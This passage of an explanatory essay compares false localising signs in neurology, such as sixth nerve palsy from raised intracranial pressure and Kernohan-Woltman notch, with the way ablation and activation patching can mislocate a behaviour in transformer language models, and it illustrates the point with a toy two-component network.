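# False localising signs in neurology and whether ablation studies can mislocate a behaviour in neural networks

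## Clinical signs, lesions and ablations: the basic terms

A false localising sign is a neurological sign that leads an examiner to expect disease in the wrong place. Part of the body stops working, but the disease is not at the site that normally controls it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks make a related inference from ablation, in which they disable one part of a network and see which behaviour suffers. They attribute that behaviour to the disabled part, and this can also mislocate it.

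In December 2003 a 45-year-old woman came to an eye clinic in Taiwan after two weeks of double vision. Her right eye had lost 90% of its outward movement, which usually indicates a problem with the right sixth cranial nerve, which runs from the brain stem to the muscle that turns the eye outward. *Unilateral Abducens Nerve Palsy in Increased Intracranial Pressure Caused by Brain Neoplasm* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2007) reports that a scan found a tumour 52 mm long at the front of her brain, just left of the midline and far from the nerve. The tumour had raised the pressure inside her skull, and this had stopped the nerve from working properly. Her double vision was gone a day after surgeons removed the tumour.

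In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose 1,024 attention heads move information from word to word. Setting the output of five of these heads to zero reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, by 40.6 percentage points, but reduced its average on four general tests by only 1.0. They take a drop in accuracy to mean that a head "was responsible for some amount of task-specific computation".

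In both cases, someone connects a lost function with a place. The doctors in Taiwan knew that an eye movement had failed and needed to find the disease, while Bair and colleagues knew which heads they had zeroed and wanted to know what those heads do. The question is when a lost function is good evidence about a place, and how anyone would notice when it isn't.

### From sign to place

When neurologists examine a patient, they assume that a particular sign indicates disease at a particular site or along a particular pathway. This is the clinico-anatomical method, which physicians developed in the nineteenth century by comparing what patients could not do in life with the damage found in their brains after death. In the 1860s, Paul Broca tied the loss of articulate speech to a small region of the left hemisphere. Some of the resulting rules are very reliable. Brain damage that paralyses one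 side of the body is nearly always in the opposite hemisphere. If damage to the cortex has paralysed only a leg, the neurologist looks near the top of the strip that controls movement.

In *False localising signs*, a review for neurologists, Larner calls a sign false localising when its cause lies away from where the sign would lead an examiner to expect disease. Weakness of the sixth nerve is the classic example. Larner adds that the sign itself is not false. The woman's sixth nerve really had failed, but it would have been wrong to infer that the disease was at the nerve. Her doctors instead saw swelling of both optic discs, suspected raised pressure, and ordered a scan.

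A lesion is damage to a particular part of the nervous system, whether a disease or an experimenter caused it. Once physicians know where a lesion is, they can look at what the patient has lost and conclude that the damaged part performs the lost function. This is called lesion-deficit inference. A scan of a healthy person doing a task shows which regions are active, but a region can be active without being needed for the task. Lesions, according to *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), give direct evidence of which regions the task needs. Researchers who ablate neural networks want the same kind of evidence.

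### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the token that comes next. It begins by turning every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every later component reads from this sum and adds its own output to it. At the end of the network, then, the vector at a given position is roughly

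final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens up to that point ("attending" to those with large weights), forms a weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes the information at each position separately. It passes the vector there through thousands of simple units called neurons and adds the output to the stream. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still like because it is easy to study, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

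A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer reads the stream, and again before the network produces its output. The same contribution therefore counts for less when the rest of the sum is large, and deleting one component slightly changes the weight of all the others.

From the final vector the network computes one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. To measure a behaviour, researchers often take the difference between two logits. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right continuation is "Mary", and the measure is

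logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. If a component raises the logits of all names equally, its effect cancels out. The logit difference also changes with partial damage, whereas accuracy may not change if the top answer stays the same. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component adds its own amount to the logit difference, ignoring normalisation. One weakness is that the measure rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, as well as when the right answer's logit rises.

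### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer component has no "off" value, so the experimenter must choose a replacement. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the network correctly continues with "Rome", and the component is one attention head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a large sample of text, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that hurts the network's performance least.

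These are different experiments. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on input x into two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the head's average and δ(x) is the part that depends on the input. Zero ablation deletes both. Mean ablation keeps μ and deletes δ(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and swaps in δ(x′), the part that belongs to another input x′. A head that always put out the same vector would therefore show no effect at all under mean ablation, and could still show a large one under zero ablation if later layers had come to rely on that constant.

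Even "the output of a head" needs a careful definition. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector, and a single matrix then mixes them before the result enters the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On a simple copying task, the effects this code measured for GPT-2 small's 144 heads had almost no correlation (0.057) with the effects of zeroing each head before the mixing. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

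### Activation patching

An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input. In activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and looks at how the output changes. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the standard procedure into three runs. In the clean run, the network processes a prompt on which it shows the behaviour, and the experimenter saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the network processes a prompt on which it doesn't show the behaviour. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one or more of the saved activations put in.

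Denoising copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. For example, with "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one, the experimenter copies the output of one MLP layer from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and checks whether the network now favours "Rome". In noising, the experimenter instead copies the layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether the network favours "Rome" less. Noising is the same operation as resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt.

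The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a component that only detects the language, or that the answer should be a place, behaves the same way in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. To find where the network represents the language, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro". Zero ablation has no such control, so it disrupts a component that matters for any of these reasons.

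### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers usually treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, uses the same terms for the two directions, but describes zero ablation only as measuring the effect of removing the component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) goes further and calls zero ablation "a clear test of necessity". *Thinking Sparks!* more carefully interprets a large effect as showing necessity under complete removal, which leaves open how much of the damage came from losing the input-dependent part.

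Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented example to show how noising and denoising can give different results. A network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour, but denoising the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted prompt.

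Redundancy produces the opposite pattern. If several components each carry enough signal to determine the answer, patching any one of them can change it, while ablating any one leaves the others to produce the same answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified transformer block that the results of patching and ablation depend on different quantities and that, without further assumptions, neither sets a limit on the other.

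"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than usual. Denoising shows that a component restores the behaviour while all the rest of the network is running, but not that it could produce the behaviour alone. When Bair and colleagues kept their task-specific heads and removed most of the others, performance was poor. *Through the Looking Glass* ran a similar test, replacing everything except the components its method had found necessary, and the network's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases at best.

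### Three meanings of "responsible"

The claim that a head is responsible for arithmetic can mean that arithmetic fails without the head, that the head carries the information that varies from one sum to the next, or that the head computes the answer. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Failure without the component is the easiest to demonstrate, and it says the least. Bair and colleagues found a head in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, L1H29, whose removal cost 81.3 points on maths. It also cost 63.4 points on programming and 37.9 on the general tests. Without this head the model often repeated one sentence of its working, or met every programming task with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. Maths needs L1H29, but then so do programming and ordinary question answering, and nobody would call it a maths head. (Bair and colleagues set such "universal"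 heads aside before choosing the five in their main experiment.)

A single large drop in accuracy can mislead for the same reason. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ablated one head in a small reasoning model, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. The equivalent ablation in a larger model of the same family was just as destructive, but ablating one of three randomly drawn early-layer heads also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from either result, in part because the models may have lost the ability to produce well-formed output rather than to reason. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which damages language models and compares their errors with those of people who have lost language, is similarly cautious. It treats the pattern of errors after a lesion as a "controlled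 stress test", not as a description of what the component normally does.

A component can instead carry the information that varies between inputs. For the sum 17 + 25, that information is which two numbers are being added. Two of the maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B seem to do this. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, which Bair and colleagues cite, found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in an expression and L15H13 to the second. Removing just these two heads accounts for most of the damage to GSM8K, about 35 points. Patching is the natural test for this role, since the experimenter can change one number, keep everything else fixed, and see which activations transfer the change to the answer. Zero ablation cannot isolate this role, because it deletes the constant part of the component's output along with the varying part.

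Attending to two numbers does not add them, so some component, or more likely several, must still compute the sum. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka summarise work by Stolfo and colleagues that places this step in a set of MLP layers, which produce the result from information that attention passes along. Neither ablation nor patching alone is enough to establish such a claim. A late head that only relays a finished answer will pass the denoising test, because its clean activation already contains the answer computed by earlier layers. To show that a component computes something, researchers have to identify its input and output and show how it turns one into the other.

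Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (an observer can read the information off the component), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. In the copying task, GPT-2 small saw four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Researchers call this sort of copying induction. Zeroing the five top-ranked heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for heads drawn at random. But zeroing them also hurt the model on unrelated arithmetic, and the extra harm to copying was not statistically significant (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Huang therefore claims no more than an intervention effect and does not say that the heads "compute induction".

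## How pressure in one place disables a nerve in another

Collier (1904), in *The False Localising Signs of Intracranial Tumour*, compared his examinations of living patients with what he found in their brains after death. According to Larner, 20 of Collier's 161 consecutive tumour patients (12.4%) had shown a sign that suggested the wrong location for the tumour. In 12 of the 20, the sign was weakness (palsy) of the sixth nerve. Most of the 20 had tumours above the tentorium, the stiff membrane between the cerebral hemispheres and the cerebellum below.

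Collier worked without scans and confirmed his cases at post-mortem, so the figure describes advanced disease. He thought false localising signs were already becoming rarer because physicians were diagnosing tumours earlier. In 1961, M. M. Gassel analysed 250 cases of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, and found the signs more often in patients with raised pressure inside the skull. Both observations suggest that the signs depend more on the pressure a tumour causes than on its location.

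### The route of the sixth nerve

An adult's skull cannot expand, so when a tumour or blood clot grows inside it, or too much cerebrospinal fluid collects around the brain, pressure rises well beyond the original site. A large mass also pushes brain tissue sideways and downwards. The first structure to fail may be far from the mass, and it is often the sixth nerve.

*Unveiling the vulnerability of the human abducens nerve* (Rotenstreich, Eran and colleagues, 2024) traces the path of this nerve, whose Latin name is abducens. The nerve leaves the front of the brain stem close to the midline and crosses a space filled with cerebrospinal fluid. It then pierces the dura, the tough outer membrane of the brain, and enters Dorello's canal, a narrow passage at the tip of the bone that houses the inner ear. A ligament forms the canal's roof, and fibrous strands fasten the nerve's sleeve to the ligament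 and to the lining of the bone. The nerve then bends about 90 degrees over the tip of the bone. It runs beside the carotid artery through the cavernous sinus, a large venous space behind the eye, and passes through a slit in the skull to reach its muscle.

A failure anywhere along this route produces much the same sign, an eye that does not turn outward. The sign therefore shows which nerve failed, but not where or why. An older author whom Rotenstreich and colleagues quote called the sixth nerve "the weakling of the cranial contents" and thought that a palsy of this nerve alone had no localising value.

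### Why this nerve and not its neighbours

The fourth nerve, which also moves the eye, has a longer course inside the skull than the sixth but rarely suffers when the pressure rises. This counts against the long-held view that the sixth nerve is vulnerable because its length gives it more places to be stretched or squeezed. *Isolated Sixth Nerve Palsy* (Kesserwani, 2021) cites measurements in 26 cadavers that put the sixth nerve at only a third of the length of the fourth. Fourth nerve palsies might be subtle enough for examiners to overlook when other eye nerves have failed too. Collier considered this in 1904. He had seen no fourth nerve palsies among his patients and denied that he had missed any, since they cause a distressing double vision that patients would have complained about.

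A better explanation is that the nerve is stretched between two points where it is held in place, one at the brain stem and the other in Dorello's canal. When a mass above the tentorium forces the brain downwards, the brain stem pulls the near end of the nerve with it, but fibrous strands in the canal stop the rest from following. The strain cuts off the nerve's blood supply, and the fibres can die where they enter the canal.

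Stretching could also explain why sixth nerve palsy occurs when intracranial pressure is abnormally low as well as when it is high. Low pressure can't squeeze a nerve, but it can let the brain stem sag, which would stretch the nerve. Rotenstreich and colleagues mention this as a possible cause in patients with low pressure.

Collier was "unable to accept" the stretching theory. He noticed that the sixth nerve leaves the brain stem pointing straight forward, whereas the other cranial nerves leave it at an angle or sideways. He argued that a tumour pushing the brain stem backward would therefore pull on the sixth nerve more directly than on the others. Larner doubts that distortion of the brain stem can explain fifth and seventh nerve palsies in patients who have raised pressure but no mass. The same doubt applies to Collier's theory of the sixth, which requires something to push the brain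 stem.

The American neurosurgeon Harvey Cushing suspected that an artery damages the nerve. *Two Cases of Oculomotor Nerve Palsy in Idiopathic Intracranial Hypertension* (Patel, Muppa and Giurgiutiu, 2026) describes his proposal that raised pressure drives pulses of cerebrospinal fluid downward, which press the nerve against an artery that crosses it near the brain stem. The artery would then constrict the nerve and leave a groove in it. This mechanism has the advantage that it doesn't require the brain stem to be displaced. But Kesserwani describes arteries indenting the nerve at this point as part of its normal anatomy, so a groove is poor evidence that an artery caused the palsy.

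Kesserwani offers two further explanations for cases in which the pressure rises evenly. The first part of the nerve lies inside the dura, where it is exposed to the raised pressure, while the part in the canal and beyond lies outside the dura and is not exposed. This difference could make the first part tug on the rest, though Kesserwani calls this explanation tentative. Raised pressure could also push the canal's roof down onto the nerve, because the roof is an elastic ligament in humans, whereas in other primates it is bone. Kesserwani supports neither explanation with measurements of the nerve or the canal in a patient with raised pressure.

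Rotenstreich and colleagues tried to explain why the nerve is prone to injury at all. They dissected the heads of mammals from mice and bats to sheep, kangaroos and gorillas, and compared them with 40 half skull bases from human adults and with five human foetuses. In most of the animals, the base of the skull is nearly flat, and the nerve runs along it with little bending. The human skull base folds sharply, and the nerve bends with it. The bending is already visible early in foetal development and is greatest around Dorello's canal and the cavernous sinus, where most theories locate the injury.

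If the fold causes the palsy, other animals should get it less often. This fits the few veterinary reports, in which changes in pressure seldom affect the sixth nerve and, when they do, usually disable the third nerve as well. The support is weak because the data are limited, as Rotenstreich and colleagues acknowledge, and because animals can't report double vision, so a mild palsy in a sheep may go unnoticed. The comparison makes it more plausible that local anatomy matters more than the nerve's length, but it doesn't show whether the nerve is stretched, squeezed or strangled, and the mechanism may differ between patients.

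### Raised pressure with no mass

Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is raised pressure inside the skull for which doctors can find no cause, and scans show no tumour or clot. It mostly affects young women with obesity. Larner cites a review by Round and Keane of 101 patients, 14 of whom had a sixth nerve palsy. Patel and colleagues also put the rate at about 14%, while Kesserwani puts it at up to 30%.

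Kesserwani's patient was a 17-year-old who began to see double after a week of severe headaches. Her left eye would not turn outward. An MRI scan of her brain was normal, but both optic discs were swollen, and a lumbar puncture showed a fluid pressure above 55 cm of water, where normal is below 25. She had been taking minocycline, an acne drug with a well-known link to raised pressure. Her doctors stopped it and gave her acetazolamide to lower the pressure. Her headaches were gone within a week and her double vision within two.

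A one-sided sign does not mean that the disease is one-sided. This patient had a sign in one eye, but the pressure was high throughout her skull, so an examiner could not have named one place as the site of her lesion. The palsy usually affects one side only, as it did in 11 of Round and Keane's 14 patients.

The order in which nerves fail fits the idea that raised pressure disables the weakest structure first. Reports of false localising seventh nerve palsy, which weakens the face, suggest that it usually appears with or after a sixth nerve palsy. Still, 87 of the 101 patients had no sixth nerve palsy, and nobody can yet predict which patients will develop one.

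### Weakness on the same side as the mass

Each half of the brain moves the opposite half of the body, because the main motor pathway crosses over on its way down. The fibres start in the cortex and descend through the cerebral peduncles, two thick stalks at the front of the midbrain, one on each side. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* (Tataranu, 2025) reports that 75–90% of them cross to the other side at the bottom of the brain stem. Damage above the crossing weakens the opposite side of the body, and damage below it weakens the same side.

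A mass in the right half of the brain should therefore weaken the left arm and leg. It can press directly on the right motor cortex. It can also push the inner part of the temporal lobe down through the notch in the tentorium, the opening that the midbrain passes through, and squeeze the right cerebral peduncle there.

A mass on the right sometimes weakens the right arm and leg instead of the left. It pushes the whole midbrain to the left until the left peduncle presses against the stiff edge of the tentorium. The fibres in that peduncle come from the healthy left hemisphere and cross to the right lower down, so the patient loses strength on the same side as the mass. An examiner who follows the usual rule will look for disease in the left hemisphere and find none.

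Kernohan and Woltman (1929), in *Incisura of the Crus Due to Contralateral Brain Tumor*, described the groove that the tentorium leaves in the peduncle, now called the Kernohan-Woltman notch phenomenon. They also collected earlier cases of paralysis on the same side as the tumour, some of which had a different cause. In 1917, for example, Tucker reported a tumour of the left temporal lobe in a patient whose left side was paralysed, but the patient also had a massive haemorrhage in the right hemisphere, which explains the paralysis without any notch.

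Doctors therefore have to rule out a second lesion before they blame the peduncle. *Kernohan's Notch* (Panikkath et al., 2013) describes a 69-year-old woman with a large clot over the right side of her brain, which had pushed the midline across by 18 mm. After surgeons removed the clot, she regained consciousness, but her right side was paralysed. An MRI showed no stroke on the left that could explain this. When her doctors went back to the CT scan from before the operation, they saw that the midbrain had shifted to the left.

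### Scans of the far peduncle

For sixty years the evidence for the notch came mainly from post-mortems. In 1990 Cohen and Wilson showed it with MRI in a living patient. *A case of Kernohan-Woltman notch phenomenon caused by an epidural hematoma* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2022) added evidence from a PET scan, which measures how much sugar tissue takes up. The patient, a man of 29, had injured the right side of his head two years earlier, and the right side of his body had been weak ever since. MRI showed a faint lesion in the left peduncle, where the PET scan gave an average of 7.74, compared with 5.87 in the right peduncle. Lin and colleagues suggest that inflammation after the injury caused the difference. The injury had also left a scar in the right frontal lobe, but the patient had no symptoms that damage to the right hemisphere would explain.

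In larger collections of cases, too, the peduncle opposite the mass is usually involved. Carrasco-Moro, Martínez-San Millán and Pascual (2023), in *Beyond uncal herniation*, gathered 102 published cases of weakness on the same side as the mass, and in 61 of them scans had shown structural damage to the opposite peduncle. The other 41 are hard to interpret because pressure can stop a peduncle from working without leaving a visible mark. Tataranu notes that scans which trace nerve fibres can show disruption where ordinary MRI looks normal. Electrical tests of the motor pathway might have settled some of these cases, but doctors had seldom used them.

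Kernohan and Woltman also found a notched peduncle in a few patients who had shown no sign of damage to the motor pathway, and they could not explain why. A notch therefore does not prove that the peduncle had failed.

Some patients have same-side weakness without any pressure on a distant structure. Tataranu describes a report of a 66-year-old man who was weak on the left after a stroke on the left side of his brain. Fibre-tracing scans showed that his motor pathways did not cross at all, so the usual rule that damage on one side of the brain weakens the opposite side of the body did not apply to him. Carrasco Moro, Barrios and Pascual (2026), in *The Kernohan-Woltman notch phenomenon model of brainstem injury*, attribute 2.5% of 121 published cases to uncrossed pathways. Acute bleeding inside the skull accounted for more than half of the 121, and slower bleeds under the dura for another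 19%.

It is unclear why the same displacement injures the peduncle in one person and spares it in another, but the width of the notch may be part of the reason. Murhega, Ghislain and colleagues (2023), in *Kernohan–Woltman notch phenomenon in patient with subdural hematoma and ipsilateral hemiparesis*, cite measurements from 100 post-mortems in which the notch was 24.5 to 39.0 mm wide. They speculate that a shifting brain presses the far peduncle against the edge more easily when the notch is narrow.

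### What happens when surgeons remove the pressure

Murhega and colleagues treated a 52-year-old man a month after a blow to the right side of his head. He arrived drowsy, with a dilated right pupil and weakness down his right side. A scan showed a large collection of old blood over the right hemisphere. Surgeons drilled two holes and drained 300 mL, and when he woke up the weakness had gone.

A recovery this fast means most of the motor fibres had survived and only stopped conducting. Recovery takes longer when the pressure has damaged the peduncle itself. Laaidi, Hmada and colleagues (2022), in *Kernohan Woltman notch phenomenon caused by subdural chronic hematoma*, reviewed 12 patients with slow bleeds under the dura and found that those with an abnormal MRI signal in the peduncle improved more slowly. In an earlier report by Moon and colleagues, one patient with no abnormality in the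 peduncle recovered from all her symptoms immediately after surgery, while another with a visible lesion there was left with some weakness.

About 70% of the patients in the 2026 analysis improved or recovered fully, and a good outcome was more likely when no lesion was visible in the far peduncle (P = 0.014). The 2023 review gives almost the same rate, 69.1%, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since the two reviews cover nearly the same decades of published reports. Doctors may also be more inclined to publish surprising recoveries than disappointing ones. *Kernohan-Woltman notch phenomenon* (Carrasco Moro, Pascual Garvi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 7 of 12 patients at a single hospital improved. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 22 patients with head injuries, of whom 77% improved but only 27% recovered completely.

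Recovery after surgery shows that the mass caused the weakness, but it is weaker evidence about how. Tataranu's patient had a tumour about 5 cm across on the right and mild weakness on the same side, and the tumour had shifted the midline by only 5 mm. Her strength was back to normal three weeks after surgeons removed the tumour. Kernohan's notch could explain the weakness, but so could diaschisis, in which an undamaged region stops working because a region connected to it is damaged. Removing the tumour could have reversed either.

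### Operations on the wrong side

Before scans existed, surgeons sometimes opened the wrong side of the skull because they relied on a false localising sign. Larner thinks imaging has made such mistakes less likely, but a scan helps only if surgeons trust it.

Murhega and colleagues retell a case, published by Wolf and colleagues in 1995, of a patient hit on the head by a golf ball. The patient's left side was weak, and a CT scan showed a blood clot on the left side of the brain. The surgeons knew that a clot on the left should weaken the right side of the body, so they decided that someone had mixed up the left and right markings on the scan, and they opened the skull on the right. They found no clot there, and a second scan after the operation showed it on the left, as the first had.

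The surgeons had two conflicting pieces of evidence and chose the wrong one. They trusted the rule about opposite sides so much that they corrected the scan to fit it. Their reasoning was understandable, since scans do get mislabelled and the rule almost always holds.

### Pupils and spinal levels

The third nerve moves the eye in most directions and narrows the pupil. When a mass forces the temporal lobe down through the notch, the lobe often presses on the third nerve on the same side. The fibres that narrow the pupil run near the nerve's surface and fail early, so neurosurgeons treat a wide, fixed pupil as a sign of a mass on that side. Larner cites patients in whom the pupil opposite the mass dilated while the pupil on the side of the mass stayed normal.

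The mechanism remains in dispute. The edge of the tentorium may compress the opposite nerve, or the nerve may kink over a ridge of bone as the brain shifts. Some researchers have suggested that the brain stem buckles as it descends, because a ligament tethers the spinal cord below. But buckling should produce other brain stem signs early, and these are often absent.

The third nerve can also fail without any mass, though this is far less common than a sixth nerve palsy. Patel and colleagues found 21 reported cases of third nerve palsy that doctors had linked to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, including two of their own, but only 13 met past or present criteria for the condition. One of their patients, a 26-year-old woman, had a drooping left eyelid and a wide left pupil. Her doctors urgently looked for something pressing on the nerve, such as a bulging artery, and found nothing. Her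 cerebrospinal fluid pressure was above 55 cm of water. Acetazolamide brought it under control, and after seven months all her symptoms had gone.

Signs of spinal cord damage can point to the wrong level of the cord. Neurologists estimate where the damage is from the level on the body below which a patient has lost feeling. They expect to be off by two or three segments, because fibres for pain and temperature climb that far before crossing to the other side of the cord. Larner describes much larger errors. Compression in the neck can cause loss of feeling that begins at mid-chest. Compression high in the chest can cause leg weakness, numbness in the lower back and difficulty passing urine, which together resemble a problem in the lumbar spine. A doctor who then scans only the lower back will miss the cause. The level suggested by the signs can be as many as 11 segments from the compression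 seen on a scan.

The mechanism is not settled. Ochiai and colleagues compared ten patients with compression in the neck, five of whom had a tight band of sensation around the chest. In those five, the front of the cord near the midline was more severely compressed. They concluded that the compression had reduced the blood supply to part of the sensory pathway. Jamieson and colleagues preferred blocked veins as the explanation, since veins work at low pressure and are easier to squeeze shut than arteries. If Ochiai and colleagues are right, the damaged tissue is in the neck. Fibres from the trunk pass through the neck on their way to the brain, and damage to some of them there feels like a problem lower down.

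### What the cases have in common

Sixth nerve palsy, the notch and the false third nerve palsy all begin with a force that spreads. A tumour that destroyed only the tissue it occupied would produce signs of damage to that tissue alone. The spreading force disables a distant structure that is more vulnerable than its neighbours because strands anchor it, an artery crosses it, or it lies next to a hard edge. The resulting sign misleads a doctor who assumes that the damage is local. Without that assumption, a sixth nerve palsy would still be useful, because it would prompt the doctor to measure the pressure.

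The spinal cases fit this description less well, since the compressed part of the cord may itself contain the damaged fibres. Larner also applies the term to conditions that involve no transmitted pressure. For example, myasthenia gravis, a disease of the junctions between nerves and muscles, can disturb eye movements in a way that normally indicates damage to a particular tract in the brain stem. The only thing all these cases share is the clinician's assumption that the sign shows where the damage is.

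To avoid mislocating the damage, doctors can look for signs of raised pressure, such as the swollen optic discs of Kesserwani's 17-year-old patient. This does not always work, because sixth nerve palsy has also been reported in patients with idiopathic intracranial hypertension whose optic discs were not swollen.

Larner suggests calling false localising signs "distant" or "remote" signs, since the signs themselves are not false. In the golf-ball case, weakness on the left was consistent with failure of the motor pathway from the right hemisphere. The surgeons wrongly assumed that whatever had disabled the pathway was also on the right.

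## What carries over from the patient to the network

A false localising sign and a misleading ablation can arise in the same way. Damage at one place (A) disables a structure elsewhere (B), and the patient or the network loses whatever B does. In the woman from Taiwan, A was the front of the brain, B was the right sixth nerve, and the lost behaviour was turning the right eye outward. In a network, A might be an attention head that an experimenter has set to zero, and B might be a later layer that no longer works properly as a result.

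The doctor and the experimenter start from opposite ends of this chain. The doctor sees the lost behaviour, knows from anatomy which structure produces it, and looks for the damage, so a doctor who assumes that the damage is local will place the disease at B. The experimenter caused the damage and knows where it is, but has to find the part that produces the behaviour, and will place the function at A if they assume that the effect is local.

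A doctor would be making the experimenter's mistake if they concluded from the Taiwanese patient's tumour and double vision that the frontal lobe turns the eye outward. Her quick recovery after surgery is evidence that the tumour stopped the eye from turning outward, but it doesn't show which structure turns the eye, even though it would have seemed to confirm the doctor's conclusion.

The mistake is understandable, because the frontal lobe does contain areas that move the eyes. *Gaze Palsy as a Manifestation of Todd's Phenomenon* describes experiments, going back to the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, in which electrically stimulating one of these areas turned both eyes towards the opposite side. The Taiwanese patient had a different problem. One eye would not turn outward, and neurologists know that this happens when the nerve to one muscle fails.

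Even identifying the failed structure from a sign can go wrong. *Apparent Defective Abduction Without Diplopia* lists other reasons an eye may not turn outward, including thyroid disease, inflammation of an eye muscle and a fracture of the eye socket. The sixth nerve may be working normally in these cases.

Neurologists have long known that an experimenter can be wrong to locate a function where damage destroys it. John Hughlings Jackson, in *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), agreed that loss of speech most often followed damage to the region Broca had singled out, but he refused to place speech there. Finding the damage that destroys speech and finding speech, he wrote, "are two different things". He also looked at what his patients could still do, and inferred that the undamaged right hemisphere handled words too, because a man who could not speak at all still understood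 "Gold is yellow".

In *One hundred years of neuropsychology*, Frisch and Métraux (2025) credit the neuropathologist Constantin von Monakow with distinguishing between a symptom and a function. A patient who cannot name objects after a stroke may have lost the connections between the areas needed for naming, while the areas are intact. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define localisation in networks as finding which parts matter for a behaviour. Their definition does not include what those parts compute.

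### A network with two components

A toy network shows how the experimenter's mistake arises. Component A writes the number 5 on every input. A signal s is 1 on some inputs and 0 on others. Component B reads both and outputs

B = max(0, 2s + A − 5).

B adds up the values it receives, subtracts 5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The intact network outputs 2 when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0, so its output distinguishes the two kinds of input.

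Setting A to zero gives B an input of 2 − 5 = −3 when s = 1 and −5 when s = 0, so B outputs 0 both times. The network's output no longer depends on s, and an experimenter who tried only zero ablation would credit A with the whole behaviour. Mean ablation changes nothing, because A's mean is 5.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value does damage. It can delete information about the input (deletion), or it can cause later components to treat the input as a different one or in a way they never treated any training input (spoofing). All the damage in the toy network is spoofing, because A holds no information about the input for zeroing to delete.

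*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports that zeroing certain tokens in an image model cut its accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, but replacing them with their average values left it at 62.1%. The paper compares this to lesion studies, in which damage spreads through connected circuits and makes a function look more localised than it is.

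A is responsible for the behaviour only in the weakest of the three senses: the behaviour fails when B reads a zero in place of A's output. Deleting A to make the network smaller would therefore break the behaviour. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because it tests this kind of dependence, showing what happens when a group of heads is completely turned off. But B needs only a 5, and a 5 from anywhere else would work. The information that varies between inputs is in s, not A, and B computes the answer.

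Checking a second behaviour would not necessarily expose the mistake. Suppose a third component, C, reads another signal t, also 0 or 1, and outputs 2t + A. Intact, it gives 7 or 5. With A zeroed, it gives 2 or 0, so the gap between its two outputs is still 2. Zeroing A destroys one behaviour and spares the other, so A appears specific to the first even though it supplies the same 5 to both. B fails because its threshold leaves it no margin. Similarly, high pressure throughout the skull can disable one sixth nerve and leave every other nerve working. Bair and colleagues discarded heads whose removal also hurt general performance, which ruled out one kind of false candidate, but a component like A would pass their filter.

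### The route of the damage and the information in A

An experimenter can trace the damage by keeping A at zero and putting B's normal output back. In the toy network this restores the behaviour completely, so the damage reached the output through B. A rough medical equivalent would be to lower the pressure in a patient's skull while the tumour is still there. If the eye recovered, doctors would have good evidence that the tumour had acted through pressure.

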